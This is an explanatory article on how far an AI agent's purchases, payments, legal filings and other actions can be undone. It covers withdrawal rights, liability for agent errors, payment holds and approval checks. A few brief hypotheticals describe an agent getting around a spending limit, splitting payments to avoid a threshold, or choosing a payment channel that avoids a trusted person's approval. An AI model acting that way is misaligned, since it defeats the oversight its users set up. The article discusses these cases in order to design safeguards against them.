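An agent that orders something usually commits its user to a contract, and restoring a backup can't undo that. A contract binds both sides once they make it. The seller may already have ordered stock or turned away another customer, so a buyer who changes their mind needs the seller's agreement to cancel. Buyers have other remedies when goods are faulty or the seller misled them. Cancellation periods are exceptions that legislatures and regulators have made for particular situations, such as buying goods unseen or borrowing against a home.

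A buyer may also be able to back out before the contract exists, because English and American law usually let someone who makes an offer withdraw it until the other side accepts. Many online shops' terms treat the order as an offer, which the shop accepts only when it dispatches the goods. If an agent orders a desk from such a shop, the customer can withdraw the order until the shop dispatches the desk, provided they tell the shop in time. Other shops accept immediately, so an operator can't rely on being able to withdraw an order.

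### The EU's 14-day right of withdrawal

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online, by phone or by post, without giving a reason. For goods, the 14 days start when the consumer receives them, or the last parcel if one order arrives in several. For services and downloads, the 14 days start on the day of the contract. If the seller never told the consumer about the right to withdraw, the period lasts another 12 months.

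Returning goods takes three steps:

1. The consumer sends the seller a clear statement of withdrawal before the period ends. It only has to leave in time, but the consumer may have to prove that it did.
2. The consumer sends the goods back within 14 days of that statement.
3. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days of learning of the withdrawal. The seller may hold the money until the goods arrive or the consumer proves they are on their way.

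The consumer normally pays the return postage and doesn't get back any extra charge for express delivery. They also pay for any loss of value caused by handling the goods more than they needed to test them. For a service that began early at their request, they pay for the part they received. For example, someone who withdraws after ten days of a 30-day service that costs €300 owes €100.

By Waghmare and Sufi's test, such a purchase is compensable, because the buyer knows which step to take and roughly what it will cost. But the right has many exclusions, among them:

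- goods that the seller makes to order or personalises
- food and other goods that spoil quickly
- sealed goods that can't go back for hygiene reasons once the consumer has opened them
- hotel rooms, car hire, catering and leisure activities for a specific date
- downloads that have started, if the consumer agreed to lose the right
- services that the seller has completed, on the same condition
- anything whose price follows the financial markets

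The right to cancel also excludes plane and train tickets. Most of the exclusions protect sellers who couldn't resell what the buyer cancelled, such as an engraved ring or a hotel room for a night that has already passed. Sellers also have the least reason to refund these purchases voluntarily.

The right also applies only when the buyer is a person acting outside their trade or profession and the seller is a business. An agent that buys a cheaper second-hand camera from a private seller on a marketplace therefore gives up the right to send it back.

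### The online withdrawal function

Since 19 June 2026, EU rules have required online sellers to let consumers withdraw from a contract through the website or app they used to make it. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, the seller must display a button or link labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, for the whole withdrawal period. The consumer gives their name, identifies the contract and chooses where to receive the reply, then presses "confirm withdrawal". The seller must acknowledge the withdrawal and record its date and time.

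Before the new withdrawal function, consumers often had to hunt for a form or write to customer support, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*. The function should also help agents, because an agent that can fill in an order form can probably fill in a withdrawal form. The consumer also gets an acknowledgement, which they may need later as proof that they withdrew.

The withdrawal function also gives agents a new way to make mistakes. Hogan Lovells explains that the second press is there to prevent accidental withdrawals. It won't stop an agent that has confidently selected the wrong order.

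An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and some countries were late. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that Germany had its version in force on time, but Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* noted shortly before the deadline that Belgium had not yet passed one. Belgian consumers still had the 14-day right to withdraw, which is much older than the button.

The same directive brought financial services sold at a distance into the main consumer law, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ directive on distance financial services contracts* (2023) explains. Consumers have 14 days to withdraw, or 30 for a personal pension. The right doesn't cover shares, foreign exchange or other products whose price moves with the market. Otherwise, a consumer could buy shares, wait two weeks and return them only if the price had fallen. An agent that buys the wrong shares can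 sell them, but its user bears any loss.

### Three American cancellation periods

US law gives buyers no general right to cancel an online purchase. The best-known US cancellation right, the Cooling-Off Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gives buyers three business days to cancel certain sales made away from the seller's usual premises. The FTC's *16 CFR Part 429* limits the rule to sales in which the seller or a representative "personally solicits" the buyer. A family that agrees to buy a $3,000 water filter from a salesman in their kitchen can cancel under the rule, but not if their AI agent orders the filter from a website, because no one personally solicited the sale.

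The rule exists because a salesman can pressure people into buying at home, and a shopping agent doesn't need that protection. The agent's mistakes are more like the ones the EU right is meant for, where someone buys goods without having seen them.

The Truth in Lending Act lets a borrower rescind some loans secured on their main home, which cancels both the loan and the lender's claim on the home. The borrower has until midnight of the third business day after signing and receiving the required disclosures and a notice of the right. Saturdays count as business days, but Sundays and federal holidays don't, so a borrower who signs on Friday 4 December 2026, and has the paperwork by then, has until midnight on Tuesday 8 December. If the lender never supplies the notice or the key disclosures, the right can last up to three years.

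The lender generally can't pay out the money until the three days have passed, so a borrower who cancels in time normally has nothing to repay. The right to cancel doesn't cover a loan to buy the home, or a refinancing with the same lender that adds no new borrowing. A buyer who withdrew from a purchase loan after the sale had gone through would leave the seller unpaid.

Air tickets have the shortest cancellation period. The US Department of Transportation requires airlines that fly to, from or within the US either to let customers cancel for a full refund within 24 hours of booking, or to hold a seat at the quoted price for 24 hours without payment. The rule applies only to bookings made at least seven days before departure.

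A daily check of an agent's bookings would only just fit within those 24 hours. But the requirement applies to airlines, not travel agencies. An agent that books through an online travel agency to save its user $8 may give up the right to cancel a $600 ticket, unless the agency voluntarily offers the same terms.

| Right | When the period starts | Length | Cost to the customer | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
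| EU: goods bought at a distance | On delivery | 14 days | Usually return postage | Business buyers, private sellers, custom or perishable goods |
| EU: services and downloads bought at a distance | On the day of the contract | 14 days | A share of the price if a service has begun | Dated bookings, transport, downloads begun with consent |
| EU: financial services bought at a distance | On the day of the contract, or when the terms arrive if later | 14 days, or 30 for personal pensions | No penalty, but possibly a charge for the service received | Products with market prices, insurance for less than a month |
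| US: Cooling-Off Rule | On the day of the sale | 3 business days | None if the goods are in good condition | Sales made entirely online, by post or by phone |
| US: loans secured on a main home | After the signature, the notice and the disclosures | 3 business days, at most 3 years | None; the borrower returns any money received | Loans to buy the home |
| US: air tickets | On booking | At least 24 hours | None | Flights within seven days, bookings through travel agencies |

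### A laptop, a concert ticket and a software licence

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 Lena, a freelance designer in Munich, has her agent buy a €900 laptop for her private use, a €120 ticket for a concert in February, and a €240 licence for invoicing software for her business. On 10 December she finds that the laptop has too little memory, the ticket is for the wrong night, and the software doesn't work with her bank.

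She can return the laptop, although a chargeback would probably have failed. It arrived on Friday 4 December, so she has until the end of Friday 18 December to withdraw. She uses the shop's withdrawal function on the 10th, posts the laptop by the 24th and gets her €900 back, less perhaps €10 for postage.

Lena can't return the ticket, because a concert is a leisure activity on a specific date. Buying through a ticket agency doesn't normally change this. In *CTS Eventim* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that this exclusion also applies to a ticket from an intermediary if the organiser would bear the loss from the buyer's cancellation. Lena can try to resell the ticket or ask the organiser for an exchange.

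Lena has no right to return the licence either, because she bought it for her business and so wasn't a consumer. If she had bought it for private use, she could have returned it until 15 December, unless the download had started and she had agreed to lose that right. Sellers often ask for this agreement with a checkbox, and an agent that ticks every box it needs to finish an order would tick this one too. Lena could tell the agent to leave the box empty, but the seller might then make her wait two weeks for the software.

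Lena could also lose the right to return the laptop if the agent fills in the business name and tax number saved in her browser, because the shop may argue that she bought it for work. The directive's preamble treats someone who buys for both personal and business use as a consumer as long as business isn't the main use, but Lena might have to argue this with the shop.

An American in the same position would have no federal right to cancel any of the three and would depend on the sellers' policies.

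### When the agent makes the mistake

A buyer needs no reason to cancel within a cancellation period, so who made the mistake matters only when the period has ended or never existed. Suppose a dentist in Ohio with five employees tells an agent to order five office chairs at $200 each. The agent orders 500, and the dentist owes $100,000.

The dentist probably can't get out of the contract by arguing that a machine agreed to it and no person did. In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the UN body that works on international trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracts that countries can copy into their own law. Under the published text (UNCITRAL, 2025), a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. An automated system's action, even one with an unexpected result, counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.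 The dentist would keep any claim against the company that supplied the agent.

*Artificial acceptance*, by the law firm Cripps, argues that applying this approach to consumers is fair to both sides because users control what they delegate and merchants can't tell whether a customer is using AI. The argument about control is fairly strong, but the one about merchants is getting weaker. Card networks now register agents and give merchants tools to identify them, so a merchant may well know that no human has looked at an order.

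#### Section 10 and the buyer's own errors

Most US states have a special rule for errors in automated transactions, which comes from section 10 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted the Act, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The rule mainly covers the opposite of the dentist's problem.

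The Arizona Legislature's version of the rule, *Effect of change or error*, covers mistakes a person makes when using someone else's automated system. For example, a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 into a shop's automated order form can cancel the order if the form gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must tell the shop promptly after learning of the error and take reasonable steps to return the goods, as the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* also require, and must not have benefited from the goods.

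A page that shows the order and asks for confirmation normally gives the shopper that chance, which is one reason shops use such pages. The dentist has a bigger problem, because the dentist's agent made the error, not the dentist. The dentist could argue that the agent's error counts as the dentist's, but the shop's confirmation page would usually still defeat the claim, because it gave the agent a chance to correct the number.

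Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) asks whether such provisions could mean that an agent's purchase isn't final until its user has had a chance to review it, and how long the user should have. It describes the practical effects as largely untested. A general review period would help users a great deal, but the wording of section 10 gives it little support, so legislatures would probably have to create one.

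Section 10 also covers changes and errors in transmission. If two companies have agreed to use a security check and only one does, that company can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by using the check. Companies whose agents regularly trade with each other could therefore benefit from agreeing on such a check in advance.

#### Mistake and what the seller knew

When no special rule applies, the dentist can turn to the ordinary law of mistake. Section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, sets out when a buyer can cancel a contract because of a mistake that only the buyer made. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and make the deal materially worse for the buyer. The buyer must not bear the risk of the mistake. The seller must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of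 it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair.

The dentist's chances therefore depend heavily on what the seller could see. If the agent wrote "for our five-person practice" in the delivery notes, the seller had reason to suspect an error. If the order came from a company called Midwest Office Supplies, 500 chairs would look normal.

The seller would also argue that the dentist carried the risk. Under the Restatement, people who know their knowledge is limited but go ahead anyway bear the risk of being wrong. A buyer who lets an agent order without review arguably does that. The dentist could reply that accepting some risk of a poor choice isn't the same as accepting a hundredfold error. That reply would be easier to make if the dentist had set a spending limit that the agent got around.

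A seller's knowledge is harder to establish when the seller is also a program. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute in Singapore, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left B2C2's trading program without market prices. The program fell back on a price its programmer had set in advance, and other traders' accounts automatically sold it bitcoin at a rate 250 times better for B2C2 than the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* reports that Quoine argued the courts should treat the programs as if they had known the price was a mistake, because human traders would have realised it was.

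The courts refused to cancel the trades, describing the programs as "mere machines" that always produced the same output from the same input. The Court of Appeal's majority instead considered what the programmer had known or believed. He had chosen the fallback price in case the market data failed, and hadn't intended to exploit anyone's mistake, so the majority upheld the trades. One judge dissented, reasoning that any honest trader who saw the price would have known at once that something had gone wrong.

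The majority's method works well for a program with a fixed price in its code, but less well for an AI agent, because nobody programmed the agent's response to a particular offer. UNCITRAL's working group considered a general rule for establishing what the user of an automated system knew or intended, but left the matter to judges.

Its model law does contain an optional article on unexpected actions. The seller can't rely on an order if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected the agent to place it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. This covers programming faults and outside interference, as well as systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result. The outcome for the dentist would be much the same as under the Restatement, because the article would help only if the seller of the 500 chairs had reason to suspect an error. The parties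 can agree to exclude the article, and a seller's standard terms might well do so.

#### Proposals and guidance for consumers

In April 2025, the European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, adopted model rules that would protect consumers further (European Law Institute, *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). One rule limits when a digital assistant's action binds the consumer if the assistant departs from what the consumer could reasonably expect. Consumers can't rely on the rules until a legislature adopts them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that companies could put in their own contracts, but the Institute hadn't approved the May 2026 draft.

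Under an existing EU directive, consumers may also be able to argue that an order placed by their agent doesn't bind them. An online seller must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay when placing an order, and an order button must make that obligation clear. Otherwise the order doesn't bind the consumer. A shop that accepts orders from agents through an API may have no button at all. The directive predates shopping agents, and it's unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement for its user. Until a court decides, a shop that wants binding orders has a good reason to ask the human to confirm them.

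Under the UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an agent that deals with its customers just as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A shop is therefore responsible if its agent rejects a valid cancellation. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

The guidance helps customers of a business that uses an agent, but it doesn't explain what happens when a shopper's own agent buys the wrong thing. The CMA's accompanying research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), comes closer to addressing this. It describes a hypothetical service that switches a household's suppliers and makes purchases, and recommends mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions. It also recommends clear accountability, "including liability if agent acts outside customer instructions", but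 doesn't specify who should pay.

### Deadlines, settlements and other final acts

Some legal acts have no cancellation period, and a court may refuse to undo them even when everyone accepts that they were a mistake. In *Williams v Williams* (2024), an English solicitor meant to apply for a final divorce order for one client but opened another couple's file in the court's online portal. The court granted that couple's order 21 minutes later. The firm noticed within two days and asked the court to set the order aside, but the judge refused because of the strong public interest in the finality of divorce. An AI agent could make the same mistake by picking the wrong customer from a list.

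An agent can also cause an irreversible loss when its mistake leads someone not to act. If it enters a court deadline in the calendar for the wrong week, the lawyer may miss it and the client may lose the case. In US federal courts, a lawyer who asks for an extension before the deadline passes usually needs only a good reason. A lawyer who asks afterwards must show "excusable neglect". The judge considers the harm to the other side, the length of the delay, the reason for it and whether the lawyer acted in good faith.

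A court may excuse a mistake even when the work was delegated. In *Pincay v. Andrews* (2004), a law firm missed the 30-day limit for an appeal because a paralegal misread the rule. An appeals court let the late appeal go ahead because the trial judge had discretion to excuse the error, but it indicated that it would probably have upheld a refusal too. A firm whose AI agent makes the same error could cite the case but couldn't count on the same result.

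Judges can't extend some deadlines. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a trial judge reopened the time for an appeal and gave Keith Bowles, a prisoner, 17 days to file, although the law allowed only 14. Bowles filed within the 17 days but after the legal limit. The Supreme Court held that he had lost his right to appeal, even though he had followed the judge's order.

An accepted settlement is a contract, and normally neither side can cancel it. Suppose a company's agent answers routine legal emails and replies "we accept" to an offer to settle the company's $90,000 claim for $20,000. The company could argue that the agent had no authority to settle, but that argument is weaker if the company had let the agent negotiate and the other side had no reason to doubt its authority. If the argument fails, the company would need another ground, such as fraud, duress or mistake; regretting the price isn't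 enough. If a federal court has already entered a judgment based on the settlement, the company can ask the court to reopen the case because of a mistake, but it must ask within a reasonable time and no more than a year after the judgment.

US law gives workers aged 40 or over seven days after signing to revoke an agreement with an employer to give up age discrimination claims, for example in return for severance pay. The agreement takes effect only when those days have passed. The worker also generally gets at least 21 days to consider the agreement before signing.

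## Which actions can be held before they take effect?

The seven days a worker has to revoke such an agreement are really a delay, because the agreement takes effect only after they end. Many irreversible actions can be held in a similar way. Gmail can't recall an email after sending it, but the email can wait in the drafts folder for a month first. How much a hold helps depends on what a reviewer can see during it.

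### Drafts and previews

A person who reviews an agent's draft email sees the finished message and can catch mistakes, such as a salary spreadsheet addressed to the wrong Sam. But mail programs often display only a contact's name, so a colleague and a supplier who are both called Sam Lee look the same. A group address such as "all-staff" doesn't show how many people will get the message. If the draft links to a shared document, the document's owner can change it after the reviewer has approved the email.

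Terraform, the program that deleted the DataTalks.Club platform, has a command called "terraform plan" that lists everything it would create, change or destroy, without doing any of it. The operator can save the plan, have someone read it, and then tell Terraform to carry out only that plan.

The plan lists the objects but doesn't describe the data inside them. The line for destroying a database looks much the same whether the database is an empty test or holds two million rows of students' work. Some dangerous changes look harmless. Terraform can't alter certain settings on an existing database, so it deletes the database and creates an empty one with the new settings. The plan marks this as a replacement, but the reviewer may have to find that word among 300 lines. A checking program could help by moving every deletion and replacement to the top and adding the size of each object.

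### Releasing to a few users first

Sometimes the only way to find out whether a change works is to let people use it. Companies often release new software to a small share of users and watch for errors before releasing it to everyone else.

Suppose an agent rewrites a shop's checkout page, and the shop shows the new page to 1% of its 50,000 daily visitors. If the page doesn't work at all, 500 people run into the problem that day instead of all 50,000. Rare faults are harder to catch. If the page fails for one visitor in 1,000, the chance that it works for all 500 is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the shop would probably see nothing wrong on the first day. If it showed the page to 10% of visitors, that chance would fall below 1%.

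The release has already taken effect for the first 500 visitors, and only the rest of it is on hold. Releasing in stages also misses faults that appear later, such as a wrong amount on a monthly invoice. It doesn't suit confidential information, since one reader may be enough to do the damage.

### Payments that wait

A merchant can split a card payment into two steps. Authorisation reserves the money in the buyer's account, and capture collects it later. A furniture shop's agent could authorise $900 for a table, and an employee could check the stock and the delivery address before capturing the payment. The reservation lapses if nobody captures the payment in time, typically within about a week for an online order.

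The authorisation confirms to the shop that the card works and the money is available, but not that the buyer's agent picked the right table. The buyer can't use the hold to think it over, because the merchant decides when to capture the payment. Before any money moves, the hold also reduces what the buyer can spend, so a $200 electricity bill may fail even if there was $1,000 in the account.

In escrow, a third party holds the money until the buyer has received what they ordered. Suppose a company's agent commissions $2,000 of drawings from an illustrator it found online. The company pays the escrow firm, the illustrator starts work knowing that the money is there, and the firm releases it once someone at the company accepts the drawings. The reviewer can inspect the actual drawings, which is better than any preview, but may not notice if the illustrator copied them from another artist.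 Escrow holds only the payment, so if the agent ordered the wrong drawings, the illustrator will already have spent two weeks on them and will probably still want to be paid.

Many companies require a second employee to approve large payments, and the bank waits until they do. The second employee usually sees the amount, the recipient and perhaps the invoice. The first employee generally saw the same things, so a good forgery can fool both. At Citigroup, two employees missed the $81 trillion entry. If an agent writes the summary that the second employee reads, the agent's mistake will probably be in the summary too, so the second employee should get the recipient's details directly from the bank.

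A cryptocurrency transfer is final within about an hour, so the owner has to arrange any longer wait in advance. On a ledger such as Ethereum, the owner can put tokens under the control of a smart contract, a program that runs on the ledger. When an agent requests a withdrawal, the contract records the request and releases the tokens only after, say, 48 hours. Until then, someone with a second key can cancel the withdrawal. The owner and anyone else can see the pending withdrawal's amount and destination address, but not who controls that address. The delay is useful only if someone other than the agent holds the second key and checks for withdrawals at least every two days.

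### India's plan to delay large transfers

In 2026 India considered a compulsory delay for ordinary bank transfers. Reported frauds in digital payments had risen from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, and the money involved from ₹5.5 billion to ₹229 billion. These figures come from *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds*, a discussion paper that India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, published on 9 April 2026. The paper says that most frauds are now authorised push payments, the kind that the UK's reimbursement scheme covers.

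The Reserve Bank proposed to hold transfers above ₹10,000, a little over $100, for one hour:

1. The customer orders the transfer.
2. The bank provisionally takes the money from the customer's account but doesn't send it.
3. For an hour, the customer can cancel for any reason. If the payment looks unusual, the bank explains why and asks the customer to confirm it.
4. If the customer doesn't cancel, the bank sends the money.

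The proposal exempted payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques. Customers could also exempt a regular payee or a single urgent transfer.

The plan was meant to address fraud, but it would also have helped with agents' mistakes. Someone whose agent had paid the wrong decorator could have cancelled the payment without the consent of the decorator's bank, and for any reason, whereas an ACH reversal is allowed only for certain listed errors. They would have had only an hour to notice the mistake, so the bank would have needed to alert them and not just the agent.

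#### What the threshold buys

Transfers above the ₹10,000 threshold account for about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. If the same shares applied in 2025, the average fraud took about ₹179,000 above the threshold and about ₹2,200 below it.

Most honest payments would also have fallen below the threshold. Only about 2% of payments on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), India's main instant payment system, exceed ₹10,000, according to Outlook Business' *Banks Pitch Yes/No Alert for Risky UPI Payments to Fight Frauds*, citing The Economic Times. But UPI handles 23.66 billion payments a month, so 2% is still about 470 million. There are roughly 105,000 reported frauds above the threshold each month. Even if all of them went through UPI, there would be about 4,500 payments above the threshold for every fraud. The exemption for merchants would have lowered that ratio,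 perhaps considerably.

Bankers were broadly willing to accept a delay but wanted the threshold raised to ₹25,000 or more, according to Rediff's *RBI UPI Delay Plan Gets Banker Backing* (2026). With a ₹25,000 threshold, the delay would still have covered between about 92% and 98.5% of the money lost to fraud, since the Reserve Bank puts nearly 92% of losses above ₹50,000.

These percentages measure how much fraud the banks would have held, and the banks would have stopped only part of it. The percentages also come from a time when fraudsters had no threshold to avoid. A fraudster who knew the limit could ask a victim for six payments of ₹9,000 instead of one of ₹54,000. An agent might split a payment in the same way to finish its task sooner. A limit on the daily total would be harder to get around.

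#### Whether an hour is enough

Fraudsters pressure their victims to keep them from stopping to think, and the Reserve Bank hoped an hour's wait would break that pressure. It admitted that fraudsters might persuade victims to exempt the payment from the delay. Fraudsters might also keep up the pressure until the hour has passed. In a "digital arrest", criminals pose as police officers and may keep the victim on a video call for hours. Business Standard's editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) reports that such cases led to over 21,900 complaints between January and August 2026, involving more than ₹6.47 billion.

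An hour is also far too short for investment fraud, because victims may believe in the investment for months. Outlook Business reports this objection too, and adds that a delay does nothing when the payer and the recipient are committing the fraud together. The National Payments Corporation of India, which operates UPI, reportedly thought India shouldn't simply copy other countries' delays, because Indian users are so used to fast payments.

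The discussion paper doesn't estimate how many frauds the delay would prevent. One senior banker told Rediff that cutting fraud by even 20% to 30% would make the delay worthwhile, partly because banks have to compensate some victims. A 20% cut would have saved about ₹46 billion in 2025. But banks would have had to rebuild systems designed to pass payments on immediately, adding more storage and a way to contact customers about held payments.

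Some small shops would have suffered as well. Many take payments through a QR code linked to the owner's personal savings account, so the system treats a sale as a transfer between two people. A shopkeeper who sold a ₹12,000 phone would have had to keep the customer waiting for an hour or trust them not to cancel after leaving.

According to Outlook Business, banks suggested instead a prompt that would appear only when a payment looked risky, for example because the customer had never paid that person before or was paying at 2 a.m. If the customer answered yes, the money would go within seconds, and if they answered no, the bank would cancel the payment. If they didn't answer, the money would go after an hour. This would inconvenience far fewer people, but a victim who trusts the fraudster would probably answer yes.

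#### The November draft

On 23 November 2026 the Reserve Bank published draft rules that left out the one-hour delay, as Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reports. The article doesn't give the Reserve Bank's reason, but the banks' objections probably played a part, since the draft followed public feedback on the April paper.

In April the Reserve Bank also suggested requiring a trusted person's approval for transfers above ₹50,000 by people with disabilities and customers aged 70 or over. The draft keeps this proposal but makes approval voluntary, opens it to all customers and lets them choose their own threshold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026).

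IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026) sets out the procedure. When a customer orders a transfer above the threshold, the bank sends the trusted person the amount, the recipient's name, account number and mobile number, and any note the customer has typed. The trusted person has an hour to agree. If they refuse or don't reply, the bank rejects the transfer.

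This check has an advantage over a simple delay because the trusted person isn't on the phone with the fraudster. But a woman who sees that her father wants to send ₹80,000 to someone called R. Kumar can't tell from the notification why he is paying. She has to ring him, and he may repeat the story the fraudster told him. The check might work better for catching an agent's mistakes. If a man's agent tries to pay the wrong decorator, his wife may well know which one they hired.

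However, the draft excludes UPI, which the April plan would have covered. A banker told Rediff that nearly 90% of transactions go through UPI. UPI's share of the money is probably smaller, because people often use other systems for large transfers. An agent that could choose how to pay could avoid the trusted person by using UPI.

Customers could also turn off a payment channel at night and limit the amount per payment, per recipient and per day, which would make splitting a payment less useful. A "stop switch" would block all new payments from the account at once, although existing recurring payments would continue. Turning payments back on would require identification at least as strong as that required to turn them off, according to Mithun MK, in *RBI draft* (2026). The Reserve Bank is taking comments until 14 December 2026 and proposes to start most of the rules on 1 July 2027.

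All of these controls fail if the agent can change them. The April paper proposed a 24-hour wait before a customer could replace the trusted person or leave the scheme. Singapore has a similar safeguard, according to the Reserve Bank of India. Banks there impose at least 12 hours of restrictions after risky steps such as setting up digital banking on a new device or paying someone for the first time. An operator could copy this by letting an agent pay existing recipients at once but holding the first payment to a new recipient overnight.

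### The UK's longer hold on suspicious payments

UK banks normally have to get a payment to the recipient's account by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the payment. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day and must need the extra time to contact the customer or someone else (Regulation Tomorrow, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, 2024). It may hold the payment only as long as necessary, up to four business days from the order (FIN, 2024).

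Under HM Treasury's (2024) regulations, the bank is also liable for any charges or interest that a customer has to pay because of the hold, whether or not it eventually makes the payment. But letting a suspicious payment through can cost the bank much more, because UK banks have to reimburse most scam victims.

India's plan would have held every large transfer for an hour and let the customer decide whether it went ahead. Under the UK rule, the bank decides, and it can hold a payment only if it already suspects fraud. It then has days to investigate, which is long enough to speak to a victim's family or the recipient's bank. The rule doesn't cover an agent's honest mistake, such as paying the wrong decorator, because no fraud is involved. A customer who wants such payments held has to arrange it through the agent's own settings.

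### What happens when nobody responds

A reviewer may be asleep or on holiday, so every hold needs a rule for silence.

| What is on hold | Who can stop it | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Email draft | Anyone with access to the mailbox | It stays a draft |
| Saved Terraform plan | The operator | Nothing changes |
| Authorised card payment | The merchant | The reservation lapses |
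| Money in escrow | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Timed lock on cryptocurrency | The holder of the second key | The transfer goes ahead |
| Transfer under India's April proposal | The payer | It goes ahead after an hour |
| Risky payment under the Indian banks' proposal | The payer | It goes ahead after an hour |
| Transfer under India's November draft | The trusted person | The bank rejects it after an hour |
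| Suspicious UK payment | The payer's bank | The bank has to decide within four business days |

For an agent that works overnight, what happens when nobody responds can matter more than the length of the hold. If payments go through after an hour unless someone objects, a mistake at 2 a.m. is final by 3 a.m. Requiring approval holds the mistake until morning, but it also holds all the correct payments. An operator could choose between these rules by comparing the harm from a late action with the harm from a wrong one. A supplier's invoice due in two weeks can wait for approval, but a reminder about tomorrow's dentist appointment should probably go out without it.

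### When conditions change after the check

Suppose an agent proposes an $80 refund in the evening. At half past eight the next morning, a colleague refunds the same customer by hand. At nine, a manager approves the agent's refund, which was correct the night before, and the customer gets $160 in total.

The facts behind an approval can change while an action is held, which programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A longer hold leaves more time for such changes. To guard against them, the system can save the facts on which the approval depended and check them again as it carries out the action. When it issues a refund, for example, it can check that nobody has already refunded the order. An approval should also expire after a while. Any edit to the action should cancel the approval, or the agent could change an email's recipient after a person had approved the email.

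Checking a held action again before it runs catches only changes that the system can detect. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own records have changed since it made the plan. But if someone has changed a server directly through the AWS website, Terraform may not detect the change before it carries out the plan.

A preview can also be wrong from the start because it runs under different conditions from the real action. An agent may test a database update on a copy with 1,000 records, where it takes a second. On the live database, with 50 million records, the same update could lock out customers for an hour.

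### Prices and emergencies

A market order is an instruction to a broker to buy or sell at once, at whatever price is available. If an agent submits an order for 200 shares when the price is $50 and the order waits an hour for approval, the price may have risen to $53. The user then pays $600 more than the reviewer expected. Even without a wait, a large order can use up the cheapest shares on offer and push up the price of the rest, so the price on the approval screen is only an estimate.

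The reviewer can approve a price limit instead. A limit order to buy 200 shares at no more than $50.50 each can't cost more than $10,100 before fees, however long the approval takes. But if the price has risen above the limit, the user gets no shares. A long-term investor can usually accept that, but for someone who has to sell shares today to pay for a house, failing to sell may be worse than selling at a bad price.

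In an emergency, waiting for approval can allow more harm. If an agent that monitors a company's servers sees a stranger copying the customer database at 3 a.m., it shouldn't have to wait until nine for permission to act. The operator can decide in advance which emergency actions the agent may take alone. Cutting the server's internet connection stops the copying, and an engineer can reconnect it in the morning. Wiping the server would also stop the copying, but it would destroy data and evidence, so it should require a person's approval.

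The same approach doesn't work when the urgent action is irreversible, such as a transfer to a hospital that won't operate without a deposit. India's April plan would have let the payer exempt such a transfer from the delay. But fraudsters also invent medical emergencies, so payers would have been most tempted to use the exemption when the delay was most useful.

### Physical acts

People can stage a physical act only up to the moment it happens. In a hospital, a pharmacist can check a drug order that an AI system has drafted, and a nurse can scan the patient's wristband and the drug's label before the injection. These checks can catch the wrong patient or the wrong dose, but not an allergy that nobody knows about. Afterward, nobody can take the drug back out. Some drugs have an antidote, such as naloxone for opioids, but it only counteracts the effects and must be given in time.

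Giving a drug slowly through a drip works like a gradual release. If the patient reacts badly after a tenth of the dose, the nurse can stop the drip before the rest goes in. The first tenth stays in the body, and that may already be too much for someone with a severe allergy.

Before an agent uses a laboratory robot to mix chemicals, a chemist can read the recipe and the robot can rehearse with water. The rehearsal shows whether the robot measures and pours correctly, but not how the chemicals react. The chemist could then try a small amount, but a mixture that stays cool in a test tube may boil over in a tank. Many reactions give off heat, which escapes through the surface of the container, and a container of the same shape that holds 1,000 times as much has only 100 times the surface.

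## How well do undo systems built for AI agents work?

Some mistakes get past every check and delay, so developers have built software to undo what an agent has done. One approach saves the old state before each action, another plans a compensating step for each action, and another blocks any action that the software can't find a way to reverse. Suppose an agent tidying up a shop's servers mistakenly runs DROP DATABASE, a command that deletes a whole database, on the one that holds the live orders. The outcome depends heavily on which approach the undo software uses.

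### Saving the old state first

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, describe software that sits between agents and the systems they work on. It gives each tool that changes something three parts. For DROP DATABASE they are:

1. Prepare: copy the database's structure and rows to a temporary folder.
2. Execute: delete the database.
3. Reverse: rebuild the database from the copy, if CoAgent has to undo the deletion.

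CoAgent could therefore restore the live orders, except any that arrived between the copy and the deletion. But it clears the temporary folder when the agent's session commits, so a shop that noticed the mistake the next morning would have no copy to restore them from.

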